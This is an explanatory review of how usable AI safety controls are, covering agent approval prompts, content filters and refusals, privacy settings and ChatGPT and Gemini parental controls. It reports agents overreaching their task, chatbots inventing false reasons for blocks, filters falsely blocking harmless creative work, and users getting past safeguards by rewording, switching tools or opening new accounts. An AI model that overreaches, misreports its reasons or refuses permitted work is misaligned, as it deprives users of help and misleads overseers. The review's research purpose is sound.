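# Usability of safety controls for generative and agentic AI systems

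## What safety controls are and what makes them usable

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Chatbots and image generators are its most familiar forms. Each runs on a model, a program that has learned from very large collections of existing material. An AI agent, also called an agentic system, uses such a model with tools that let it run code, edit files, browse websites, send messages or spend money, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An agent's mistake can do damage immediately, for example by deleting a file or moving money, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only if a reader believes it.

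A safety control is any feature meant to prevent, limit or reverse harm from an AI system. Some controls work automatically, and the people they protect may never know they exist. Others, such as settings, buttons and on-screen questions, work only when someone uses them correctly. Usability is how well people can find these controls, understand what they do and get the result they want.

### Who operates the controls

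| Operator | Typical controls | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Refusals | Reword the request or give up |
| The company building the product | Content filters, sandboxes, limits on tools | Usually nothing |
| An administrator | Rules for a whole workplace or school | Work within them, or ask for an exception |
| A parent | Limits on a child's account | The parent sets them up; the child lives with them |
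| The user | Privacy settings, approval prompts, standing rules, stop and undo | Nearly everything |

A refusal is a control built into the model, a response that declines all or part of a request. A company that builds a product on the model can add a content filter, a separate system that blocks a user's input or the model's output. Refusals and content filters are both guardrails, the general name for controls that restrict what a model may receive, output or do. For agents, the company may also provide a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach.

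Software administrators set rules for everyone at an employer or a school, and parents do something similar for a child. Users handle the remaining controls. The most demanding of these is the approval prompt, a request to allow or deny an agent's action before it runs. A user who tires of prompts can often write a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance to allow, forbid or be asked about a whole class of actions.

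Many controls have more than one operator. For example, a company builds a bypass mode, which lets an agent act without approval prompts. An administrator may be able to lock it, and otherwise the user decides whether to turn it on. An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user, which moves a decision from the bottom row of the table to the second row.

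Whether software should make such decisions for users is an old question in computer security. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor (2008) advised designers to leave people out wherever software is likely to decide better. Early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about every virus they detected, while later ones repaired or quarantined infected files automatically. Cranor also recognised reasons to keep a person involved, since software may lack the context to decide, or a fully automatic rule may be too restrictive, slow or expensive. For example, software can't reliably choose which old files to delete, because only their owner knows which ones matter.

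### Six steps from prompt to outcome

Suppose a person asks an agent to free up space on a laptop. The agent proposes to delete a folder called "old exports", and an approval prompt appears. The person has to notice the prompt, understand it, decide, and express the decision. The software then has to enforce the decision, and the person needs a way to recover if the decision was wrong.

Users may not notice the prompt if it opens behind another window or scrolls past among lines of the agent's progress report. Cranor divides noticing into two steps, turning attention to a message and keeping it there long enough to take the message in. In an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites, most users did not look for the padlock icon that marks a secure website.

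The person then has to understand the request, including which files are in the folder and whether deletion sends them to the trash or destroys them. Most people can't tell either from a prompt that shows only a typed command, and sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the answer at all. If the agent moved last year's photographs into "old exports" ten minutes earlier, even a careful reader of the prompt can't know they are there. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in office work. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, and the prompt then asks for permission to send the auditor the report. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, even though the report contains the invoice rows.

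To decide whether to allow an action, users must understand it and judge whether it fits their request. Someone who asked an agent to free up space may have meant only temporary files, in which case deleting other files is overreach, an action beyond what the user's task authorised. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. Their choices depended on the action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, their familiarity with the agent, and the environment in which it was running. Trust and time pressure also affected how closely they examined the action.

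The interface may not let people express what they have decided. If it offers only "allow" and "deny", someone who wants to delete half of the folder can't choose that. A denial is also ambiguous, since it can mean "not this folder" or "stop deleting things", and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools separate the two. Layout also affects what people choose. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the banners that websites use to ask visitors for permission to track them, and found that placing options behind extra clicks shifted people strongly towards whatever was easier to reach.

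Next, the software has to enforce the person's answer. If it blocks only the command the person refused, an agent still trying to free space could delete the same files with a different command. Approvals can fail too, because the action that runs may differ from the one the person read. Hossain and colleagues propose tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient shown on the screen, and requiring a new check if any of them changes.

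People will still get some of these decisions wrong. Restoring a folder from the trash takes a minute, but if a folder with no backup is permanently deleted, years of photographs may be lost. An agent has already deleted email that a researcher wanted to keep.

The steps up to the person's decision adapt a model from research on warnings. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) used that model in *Android Permissions* and concluded that a failure at any step makes all the later ones irrelevant, so losses compound. If each of the four human steps went right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the person would convey their real wishes only about 41% of the time. Cranor treats the stages less strictly, as a checklist for finding faults, because people skip some and repeat others. Recovery also doesn't depend on every earlier step succeeding, since a working undo can help someone who never saw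 the prompt.

### False blocks and misses

| | The control stops it | The control lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request or action | Correct stop | Miss |
| Harmless request or action | False block | Correct pass |

A false block (a false positive) stops something harmless, and a miss (a false negative) lets something harmful through. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other because harmful and harmless cases overlap. A content filter typically scores each message for how likely it is to be harmful, then blocks everything above a cut-off. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words and get the same score, in which case the filter blocks both questions or allows both, depending on how strict the cut-off is.

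When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions a control stops can be harmless, even if it has a low error rate. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 agent actions are harmful, and a control catches 9 of them while wrongly stopping 1% of the harmless actions. It stops 9 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so about 11 of every 12 stops are false alarms. A person who reviews them may not keep checking for long.

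The same trade-off appears when people make the judgments. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 960 requests from an agent, half of them harmless and half in violation of the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the harmless ones. With a design that showed the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests and 85.8% of the harmless ones. Each design was tested on 120 requests of each kind, so participants using the second design approved 37 fewer unsafe requests and rejected 7 more harmless ones.

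Better evidence helps people tell the two kinds of request apart, while a stricter cut-off only makes refusal more common. The evidence also takes time to read, and the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. The study was small and exploratory, so the direction of its results is more reliable than the exact rates.

### Earlier research on permissions and warnings

Installers, phones and browsers showed permission requests long before agents did, and researchers have measured how people respond to them. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that precedes many software installations, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less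 likely to consent. In MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, about 2,500 users spent a median of 6 seconds on the licence page.

The usual explanation is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain imaging and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. The effect was weaker for warnings that changed their appearance. This activity reflects how people see a warning more than how they decide to respond, and someone can recognise a warning at a glance and still obey it.

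Users also carry habits from one message to another. Those in Böhme and Köpsell's study seem to have applied a habit learned from licence agreements to a dialog that only resembled one. Cranor warned that frequent alerts about minor hazards may lead people to ignore similar alerts about serious ones. The comparable problem with coding agents is approval fatigue, in which people who have received many approval requests tend to approve more with little review.

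Phone permissions failed mostly at the first two steps. In 2011 an Android phone listed an app's permissions once, on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory, and in both groups 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow. Felt and colleagues did not call the system a complete failure, because a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel, and such people might protect others by writing about it in app reviews.

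Results like these gave users a reputation for ignoring warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested whether they deserved it, using more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox displayed in ordinary use. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm a website's identity. They clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malware and about phishing sites, which trick visitors into giving up passwords.

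False alarms probably explain part of that contrast. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings was almost never wrong, while a badly configured server could trigger an SSL warning on an honest site. But Firefox users clicked through only 33.0% of their SSL warnings, so the browser made a difference too. Firefox remembered exceptions by default, so a user who trusted a misconfigured site saw one warning about it, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Repetition raises the click-through rate because each click-through on the same site is counted separately. Akhawe and Felt thought it might also make users less attentive to warnings, although they did not measure how often people returned to the same sites.

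Extra clicks strongly affected cookie choices but seem to have mattered little for Firefox's SSL warning. Bypassing the warning took three clicks, and 84% of the users who made the first two also made the third. Presumably most people care more about reaching a page they want than about cookies, so they are more willing to click through.

Field data of this kind also help check laboratory results. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Hossain and colleagues' study was similarly artificial, since its volunteers ruled on invented requests with none of their own files or money at stake.

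Programmers were among the first to get approval prompts from agents, and everyone Salerno and colleagues studied worked in software. Even they were often unsure what an agent was doing behind the scenes. Consumer agents can now send email and make purchases from accounts that users connect, so similar approval requests reach people who have never had to read a command or a file path. The older research only partly applies to these requests. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, which its designers could label and explain in advance. An agent chooses its actions during the task, and as Salerno and colleagues point out, the person answering has to judge both what the action will do and whether it is part of the task.

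## Refusals and content filters in chatbots and image generators

Many people learn about refusals and content filters only when a request fails. An input filter, the model itself or an output filter can block a request, and the user sees something different in each case.

### Where a request can stop

An input filter usually returns an error or a policy notice instead of an answer. The notice tends to refer to the prompt as a whole, which is little help if the prompt is long. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which models from six providers had to read up to 1,024 encyclopedia summaries at once. Two of the providers rejected some of these prompts as sensitive or high-risk, so one paragraph could block a prompt of 126,000 tokens (words and parts of words). The rejections did not identify the passage responsible.

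An input filter can also misclassify a whole type of harmless text. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test built from puzzles hidden in stories, a content filter stopped 585 of 600 requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored at least 0.91 out of 1 on the 14 requests it answered, so it could do the task. The same puzzles reached Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, without being blocked.

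A model's refusal appears as ordinary conversation, so it can be hard to recognise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by wording into explicit ones, such as "I can't help with that", and ones the reader must infer, such as "I don't feel comfortable". The model may add an apology, a hedge, a general moral principle or a reminder that it is an AI.

An output filter acts after the model has produced its output. According to the company policies that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected for *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, a tool may remove or blur the finished result. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which ran Anthropic's models on a set of research questions for AI assistants, records 23 blocks on a question asking for the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson single. In one run, the block came after the model had taken 11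 turns. The filter may have been meant to prevent the copying of song lyrics, but the error mentioned only a "content filtering policy". Of 21 blocked attempts at this question and one other, 4 succeeded on a later run.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked regular chatbot users in the UK how they had noticed a refusal. The chatbot had shown its policy to 199 of them and an error to 47, while 159 noticed that it was withholding the information they wanted. Someone who sees only an error can't tell whether the prompt caused the block or the model happened to produce something the output filter caught. Changing the prompt makes sense in the first case, but in the second the same prompt may work next time.

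### Five ways to answer the same request

Companies can choose how a model words its refusals, and the wording strongly affects how people feel about them. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared full answers with four kinds of refusal. Each of 480 participants in the United States put two questions to each of four chatbots, for a total of 3,840 question-and-answer pairs. The questions were worded neutrally, but a short background story gave the participant either a harmless or a malicious reason for asking each one.

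One question was "How can I check someone's academic achievements?" In the harmless story, the participant was an employer checking a job candidate's education. In the malicious one, the participant wanted to get into a university's database without permission. The table gives invented examples, which fit the study's definitions, of how a chatbot might answer the employer under each strategy. The last column gives the average change in satisfaction compared with a full answer, across all the questions. Full answers scored about 5.5 on the seven-point scale.

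| Strategy | Example answer | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." | −3.45 |
| Refusal with an explanation | "I can't help with that, because academic records are private." | −2.68 |
| Redirection | "I can't tell you how to look up a person's record, but I can suggest interview questions about education." | −2.74 |
| Partial compliance | "Universities keep records of the degrees they award, and many employers check qualifications when they hire." | −1.41 |
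| Full compliance | "Ask the candidate for an official transcript, or for written consent to confirm the degree with the university." | 0 |

Partial compliance means giving general information without the specific details that would let someone act on it. It worsened participants' ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did on every measure, including helpfulness, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. Explanations and redirection scored about the same on satisfaction, though participants found explanations more transparent.

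Partial compliance probably did best because it doesn't look much like a refusal. By the study's definition it is deliberately vague, and it never states that anything is missing. Participants rated it only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, and direct refusals 4.18 points less. Zheng and colleagues compare it to the polite vagueness people use to avoid straining a relationship. It may also have done well because it gives people some information on the subject they asked about. The experiment can't separate these two reasons, because no version gave the same general information and openly said it was leaving out the rest.

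The participants' assigned motives made almost no difference on average. For satisfaction, motive had an effect size of 0.000, where 0 means a factor explains none of the variation in ratings, while how well the answer matched the participant's expectations had an effect size of 0.733. The study's design weakens this comparison. Participants rated both their satisfaction and how well the answer matched their expectations, and someone who dislikes an answer will tend to mark it down on both. They were also playing a part with nothing at stake, and their character wanted an answer whether the story was harmless or malicious, so a refusal was a disappointment either way.

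Zheng and colleagues also report that people with malicious roles reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones, but their regression doesn't really support this. It includes a separate penalty for answers that did not fit the motive, which applied to every refusal of a harmless request. With that penalty included, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points for harmless motives and 3.3 points for malicious ones, compared with a full answer to a harmless request. People therefore seem to mind a direct refusal somewhat more when their motive is harmless. Partial compliance lowered satisfaction by about 1.6 points for both.

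### Whether a popular refusal is a safer one

None of these ratings measures harm. Zheng and colleagues used only innocent-looking questions and checked that the answers contained nothing harmful, so their results can't show whether partial compliance reveals too much when a request is dangerous. General background about checking qualifications is harmless, but on some subjects even a general outline could help someone planning harm.

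Satisfaction is also a poor target. Participants with malicious roles were happiest when the chatbot complied in full, so a company that designed only for satisfaction would stop refusing altogether. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found a similar preference in an experiment where the chatbot refused for lack of knowledge rather than for safety. Each of the 599 participants rated 18 responses, which included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, a few refusals. People recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, yet they still found them more satisfying than refusals.

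Partial compliance can also mislead users. Participants rated it the most transparent of the four kinds of refusal, although it is the only one that hides that it is a refusal. The employer in the example might conclude that the chatbot has nothing more useful to offer. A nurse who gets a vague answer about a lethal dose might think it is complete, which could do more harm than an open refusal that sends the nurse to a drug reference.

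Frequent users may also come to resent vagueness. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. One user said that blunt refusals had made her feel ashamed. She still came to prefer them to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflaged", because a blunt refusal at least showed her that something she had written had triggered a safeguard.

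The same study suggests that people's opinions of a refusal can change with time. Survey respondents rated the long-term effects of several real refusals at 4.07 out of 7 on average, and the short-term effects at 3.49. One interviewee had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. The sample was small and most of the refusals came from online complaints, so the averages are weak evidence about refusals in general. Still, a rating taken straight after the refusal, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, would have missed the interviewee's change of mind.

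Zheng and colleagues also tested nine models, which used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. The researchers present this as a gap between how companies train models and what users want. Rewarding vague answers would be a risky way to close that gap. It would be more honest to keep the general information and add a sentence saying what the answer leaves out. Users would probably like that somewhat less than the version in the experiment, but they would know to look elsewhere for the rest.

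### What policies promise and what users describe

Gao and colleagues compared companies' rules with users' experience of them. In late 2024 they read the content policies of 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They then analysed 130 Reddit posts, with 3,839 comments, from people who had used six of the tools for creative work. The policies covered prohibited content thoroughly, but they were scattered across many pages and gave few details of how enforcement worked. Seven mentioned automated detection and five mentioned human review.

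Reddit users described successful blocks of pornography, scams and hate speech on all six tools, and some were grateful for these blocks. They also described many false blocks. We can use these posts to identify problems but not to estimate how common they are, because people are more likely to post about a block that annoyed them than about a session without problems.

Users of five of the six tools complained about how refusals were explained. Many had received only a general notice of a policy violation or a sentence such as "I can't assist with that request". Several image generators appeared to block particular words, but none published a list of them. One person who wanted a portrait concluded that the word "headshot" had triggered a rule against violence.

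Asking the chatbot why something was blocked often doesn't help, because the model may have no access to the filter's decision. When one user asked ChatGPT why one of four requested pencil sketches of foxes had been blocked, it replied that it didn't know. Other users got explanations that made no sense, and one suspected that the model was making them up from the prompt. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found a similar problem with limits unrelated to safety. When chatbots told people that they were unable to do something, the reasons they gave were not always correct.

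Inconsistent enforcement made blocks even harder to understand. Microsoft's Copilot blocked a user's request for a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married, but allowed a wedding between two other comic-book characters, Nightwing and Starfire. Some of this inconsistency is due to chance, because an image generator makes a different picture each time and an output filter may block one version and allow the next. People who don't know this look for other causes. Users in the Reddit discussions suspected hidden rules, judgments based on their past behaviour, and developers' personal biases.

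Users made similar complaints about OpenAI's video generator Sora a year later. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one user who wrote, "AI allowed this yesterday but not today." Others said that videos disappeared without explanation and that they had no way to appeal. The study concludes that many users accept moderation and object mainly to its opacity.

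Only 5 of the 14 policies that Gao and colleagues read clearly described a way to appeal without legal action. Most of those appeals covered account restrictions, so they couldn't help someone with a single blocked picture. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users on its help page to try a different prompt if they were unhappy with a blurred image. Appeals could also be slow or automated. One person waited five months to recover an OpenAI account, and a Midjourney user who appealed received a stock message from an "AI moderator".

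Users of all six tools complained about how the tools handled creative work. Filters treated horror and fantasy as violence, and romance and some art as sexual content. Many of these decisions followed the written rules, but users argued that the rules made little sense for fiction. A medieval story will probably contain fighting, and some of the blocked material would have been acceptable on television or in books for young teenagers. Users also found that chatbots made their stories bland and positive. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's training, since no filter had blocked anything.

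False blocks use up users' time and, on plans with a message limit, part of their allowance. They can also make people cautious. One former user of ChatGPT's image generator described thinking of an idea, worrying that it would trigger a warning, and not trying it. A company that counts only blocked requests will miss these cases.

### What people do after a block

When a chatbot refuses a request, some people reword it or explain what they meant, while others switch to a different tool or give up. In mid-2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed UK adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Of the 834 people who said whether a chatbot had ever refused them a task, 351 (42%) said that it had. Of these, 231 had tried to get the answer anyway, and about half of the 231 had tried more than once.

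Their reasons were almost evenly divided. 129 people wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information, with some giving more than one reason. Grosse and Ebert call all of these attempts jailbreaking, the usual name for getting around a model's safeguards. Their definition also covers rephrasing an innocent question. One respondent wanted a gory scene for a book, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

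Most people in the survey who persisted gave reasons such as curiosity or fun, so persistence alone is weak evidence of bad intent. The survey can't show how many people wanted to cause harm, because a nurse and a poisoner could both give "specific information" as their reason. It also relies on what people were willing to admit, and chatbots have changed a good deal since 2024.

People with a legitimate need usually respond to a refusal by trying to correct the misunderstanding. One man in Tang and colleagues' study told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He would have preferred it to ask what he meant, and other interviewees also wanted the chance to clarify before a refusal. People with harmful intent may also persist, and in a company's records both groups appear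 as a blocked request followed by another attempt.

Strict penalties for retrying a blocked prompt are unfair. All 14 of the policies that Gao and colleagues studied forbade users from bypassing the tool's restrictions, including the policy for DreamStudio, whose help page told people to try another prompt. Five of the 14 tied account restrictions specifically to prohibited content. If a company counts every blocked prompt towards a ban, novelists and illustrators will move closer to a ban along with the people the rule targets. Severe or repeated violations that a person has reviewed are better evidence of misuse than a count of blocked prompts.

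Added context helps a model distinguish between these users. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested responded differently depending on whether the motive they were given was harmless or malicious. But a model can't check whether the context is true, so it seems reasonable to give a stated purpose more weight when a lie would do little damage, as with a battle scene in a novel, and much less when the possible harm is severe.

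Switching tools often works because companies' filters differ so much. In the *EnigmaForge* test, the number of filtered requests ranged from 0 to 585 out of 600, depending on the model. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees moved from ChatGPT to Gemini for the same reason and found Gemini less deep but willing to give some guidance. People with harmful aims can switch too, which limits what a strict filter can achieve. A false block may also send an ordinary user to a tool with weaker protection, much as frequent approval prompts lead some users of agents to turn the prompts off.

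Giving up after a refusal can be the right outcome when the request was harmful, but a user in distress may lose a source of support. One interviewee eventually accepted that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe", but still felt that nobody could help.

### Explanations and appeals

An explanation can make a refusal more acceptable. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, refusals with a reason scored 1.53 points higher than direct refusals for transparency and 0.91 points higher for ethical appropriateness. Nahar and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how often people encounter refusals. When 2 of 18 responses were refusals, a short reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When 4 of 18 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reasons in that study were single clauses about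 missing or conflicting information, so fuller explanations might do better. Still, a company whose tool often refuses harmless requests should probably reduce those refusals before improving their wording.

Gao and colleagues recommend that tools show users at which stage a request was stopped and which rule it may have broken. They also want companies to publish hidden rules, including complete lists of banned words.

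The main objection to detailed notices is that they help people who are looking for gaps in the filter. If a notice names the exact word that caused a block, or shows how close the prompt came to the cut-off, the user learns something about the filter from each failed attempt. The concern is realistic, since the study of Sora found users who treated restrictions as puzzles and exchanged ideas for solving them. But the rules were opaque at the time, so secrecy had not prevented this. None of the experiments measured how much explanations add to misuse.

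Companies can resolve much of the conflict between explaining refusals and protecting filters by choosing which details to disclose. An honest user mainly wants to know at which stage the block occurred, which general rule applied, whether it affects the account and what to do next, while someone probing the filter gains most from knowing the exact trigger. A notice could read: "Your prompt was fine, but the finished image may have contained nudity. This does not count against your account. You can try again or ask for a review." This notice would have answered many of the complaints on Reddit while revealing little about how the filter works.

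Publishing every banned word gives most users more information than they need, and the benefit doesn't seem worth the risk when the list protects against serious harm. For an ambiguous word such as "headshot", the tool could ask whether the user wants a portrait. Answering falsely would gain the user very little, because the tool would then generate a portrait.

Explanations must also be true, even when they are worded kindly. When a filter stops a request, the explanation should come from the filter's own record, since a model without access to the decision may generate a wrong reason. Tang and colleagues' interviewees preferred messages that didn't blame them, and one liked a companion app, Replika, for saying that it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". But if a company rule caused the refusal, that message gives the user a false reason and a false hope that the app will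 soon learn.

Appeals let a company correct a filter's mistakes without publishing what triggered it. A reviewer can see exactly what set off the filter, reverse the decision and report the false block to the people who maintain the filter, while the user learns only the result and the general rule. Appeals must cover individual blocks as well as account bans, and they must be quick, because an answer in five months doesn't help an illustrator with a deadline. Human review of every blocked picture would be expensive, so a company might begin by reviewing bans and harmless-looking prompts that are repeatedly blocked.

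Gao and colleagues also suggest softer responses where a false block is likely, such as a warning, a mask over the image or a modified result. They propose letting users adjust filters for different tasks, so that a horror writer could allow more violence than a teacher would. They would limit this option to people with a record of acceptable use and combine it with parental controls, because children and malicious users could otherwise loosen the filters.

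## Privacy settings and parental controls

Most privacy and family controls, like adjustable filters, help only people who find the setting and choose well. Chatbots usually save every conversation to the user's account. A memory feature can carry details from one conversation into the next, and the company may use what people write to train its models. ChatGPT does all of this by default, so users who object have to turn the features off.

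### Nine controls for people who confide in chatbots

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine privacy and security controls. They then recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant read descriptions of four of the controls, one at a time, and imagined a new chatbot that offered each one. On seven-point scales, they rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they would expect it to be.

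The table uses odds ratios to compare each control with deleting a single conversation. If someone has an even chance of giving deletion one of the top two ratings, a ratio of 0.25 means they have a one-in-five chance of rating the other control that highly. Where a ratio is above 0.7, the difference from deletion could be due to chance.

| Control | What it lets the user do | Willingness | Protection | Helpfulness |
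|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete account and data | Erase the account and everything stored in it | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Delete conversation | Erase chosen conversations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anonymous chat | Keep a conversation out of the saved history | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Optional login | Chat without an account | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sharing controls | Keep a conversation private or make it public | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
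| Memory toggle | Stop the chatbot recalling past conversations | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Multifactor authentication | Require a second proof of identity at login | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Training opt-out | Keep conversations out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Local-only processing | Run the AI on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The two kinds of deletion scored highest on willingness, and local-only processing scored lowest. Participants felt least protected with the training opt-out. Whether they had anxiety, low mood or relationship trouble in mind made no significant difference.

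A low ratio means a control appealed to people less than deletion did. The statistical model compares the nine controls only with one another, so people might still prefer a control with a low ratio to having no control. Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write that a control reduced willingness to use a chatbot, but this comparison can't show that.

### Misunderstanding, doubt and friction

Local-only processing can be one of the strongest protections on the list because the company never has to receive the conversation. Only 4% of the participants who rated it had used it, and written comments from 33 people showed that they were confused about it or misunderstood it. One thought it meant continuing the conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Some who understood it expected it to make the chatbot less capable.

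Many participants had not considered that a company might train on their conversations until they read about the training opt-out. Some then feared that their words would appear in other people's chats whether or not they opted out. A company that trained on every conversation and offered no opt-out might therefore make people feel safer while protecting them less, so how protected people feel is a poor measure of a privacy control.

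The study probably understates the confusion, because Kwesi and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more questions about what the controls did. They recommend describing what a control achieves rather than how it works, for example by writing "Your conversations never leave your device" instead of "Local-only processing". This seems sensible, but they did not test the new wording.

People understood deletion much better, and 46% of those who rated it had already used it on emotional conversations. However, across all the controls, 121 participants doubted that companies would honor the settings, while 116 said such controls would let them write more honestly. Forty participants expressed both views.

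Their doubts have some basis. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a risk assessment by a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, a deletion request to OpenAI keeps data out of future training but doesn't remove it from models already trained on it. A delete button could therefore leave users more exposed than having no button, if it leads them to confide more. Kwesi and colleagues suggest showing users what data exists before and after deletion. The same screen would be a good place to state what deletion can't undo.

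Memory involves a trade-off. Participants felt less protected by a memory toggle than by deletion, but they expected the chatbot to be about as helpful, and many valued not having to retell their story every time. Erasing memory can also remove a warning sign. A Common Sense Media tester using a 13-year-old's account described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended speaking to an adult. Common Sense Media wants such requests from teenagers to count as a safety concern.

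Multifactor authentication, which might ask for a fingerprint or a code sent by text, made people feel as protected as deletion did. Many were thinking of someone close to them, such as a suspicious spouse or relatives who knew the phone's passcode. But multifactor authentication scored much lower on willingness, and some participants said that people who are anxious or depressed need help immediately and have little energy for logging in. Only 22 people raised this kind of objection, while 109 described the extra step positively. Others disliked any login because it tied their secrets to their name.

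Kwesi and colleagues recommend explaining the trade-off and letting each user choose. Another option is to require the extra step only for opening old conversations. Someone in distress could then start a new chat immediately, and a spouse who picked up the phone still couldn't read the earlier ones.

### Parental controls in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025 and extended them in August 2026, when it launched a teen mode, ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how the controls work as of December 2026. Either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation from the settings menu, and the other must accept it. The parent can then change certain settings, which the teenager can see but not change.

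Memory, voice, image generation, a sensitive-content filter and the use of the teenager's conversations for training are all on by default. Study mode, which guides students through a problem instead of solving it, is off by default. So are study hours, which start new chats in study mode at scheduled times, and quiet hours, which block ChatGPT. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing therefore gets no time limits and leaves the conversations available for training. Some changes apply only to new conversations, so an existing chat may continue under the old settings.

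Parents can't read any conversations. They may receive an alert if trained reviewers identify a serious concern about self-harm or possible signs of disordered eating, or if OpenAI closes the account over conversations about violence. The alert briefly describes the concern but doesn't include the transcript.

Either person can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent is notified but loses the settings and the alerts. The controls therefore depend on the teenager's continued agreement.

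Parental controls apply only to the linked account, so a teenager can avoid them by opening another account or using ChatGPT without logging in. The parent gets no notice because the original account is still linked. Consumer Reports described both methods when the controls were new. LiFO's *ChatGPT*, an article in Greek, reports that a father got around the original controls in five minutes by opening a new account on the same computer. OpenAI's guide for parents covers neither case. Teen mode can still protect a second account, but only if the teenager gives their true age or OpenAI's software estimates it correctly.

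Google, by contrast, keeps its Gemini chatbot off for supervised accounts of children under 13, or under the local age limit, until a parent turns it on in Family Link, an app for managing a child's account and devices. The parent gets an email when the child first uses Gemini and can turn it off at any time. Google requires the child's consent before a parent can add supervision to the child's existing account, so an older child has a say, much as a ChatGPT user does.

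The Gemini switch applies only to the supervised account, but Family Link also lets a parent see which apps the child uses, approve new ones and block others. A parent could therefore block another chatbot's app on the child's phone, which ChatGPT's own controls can't do. Neither system covers a friend's phone or an unsupervised computer.

### Independent tests

Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT between July and September 2026, about half of them after teen mode launched. It rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Some protections worked well, including the refusal of romantic and sexual roleplay, but most controls parents rely on performed poorly.

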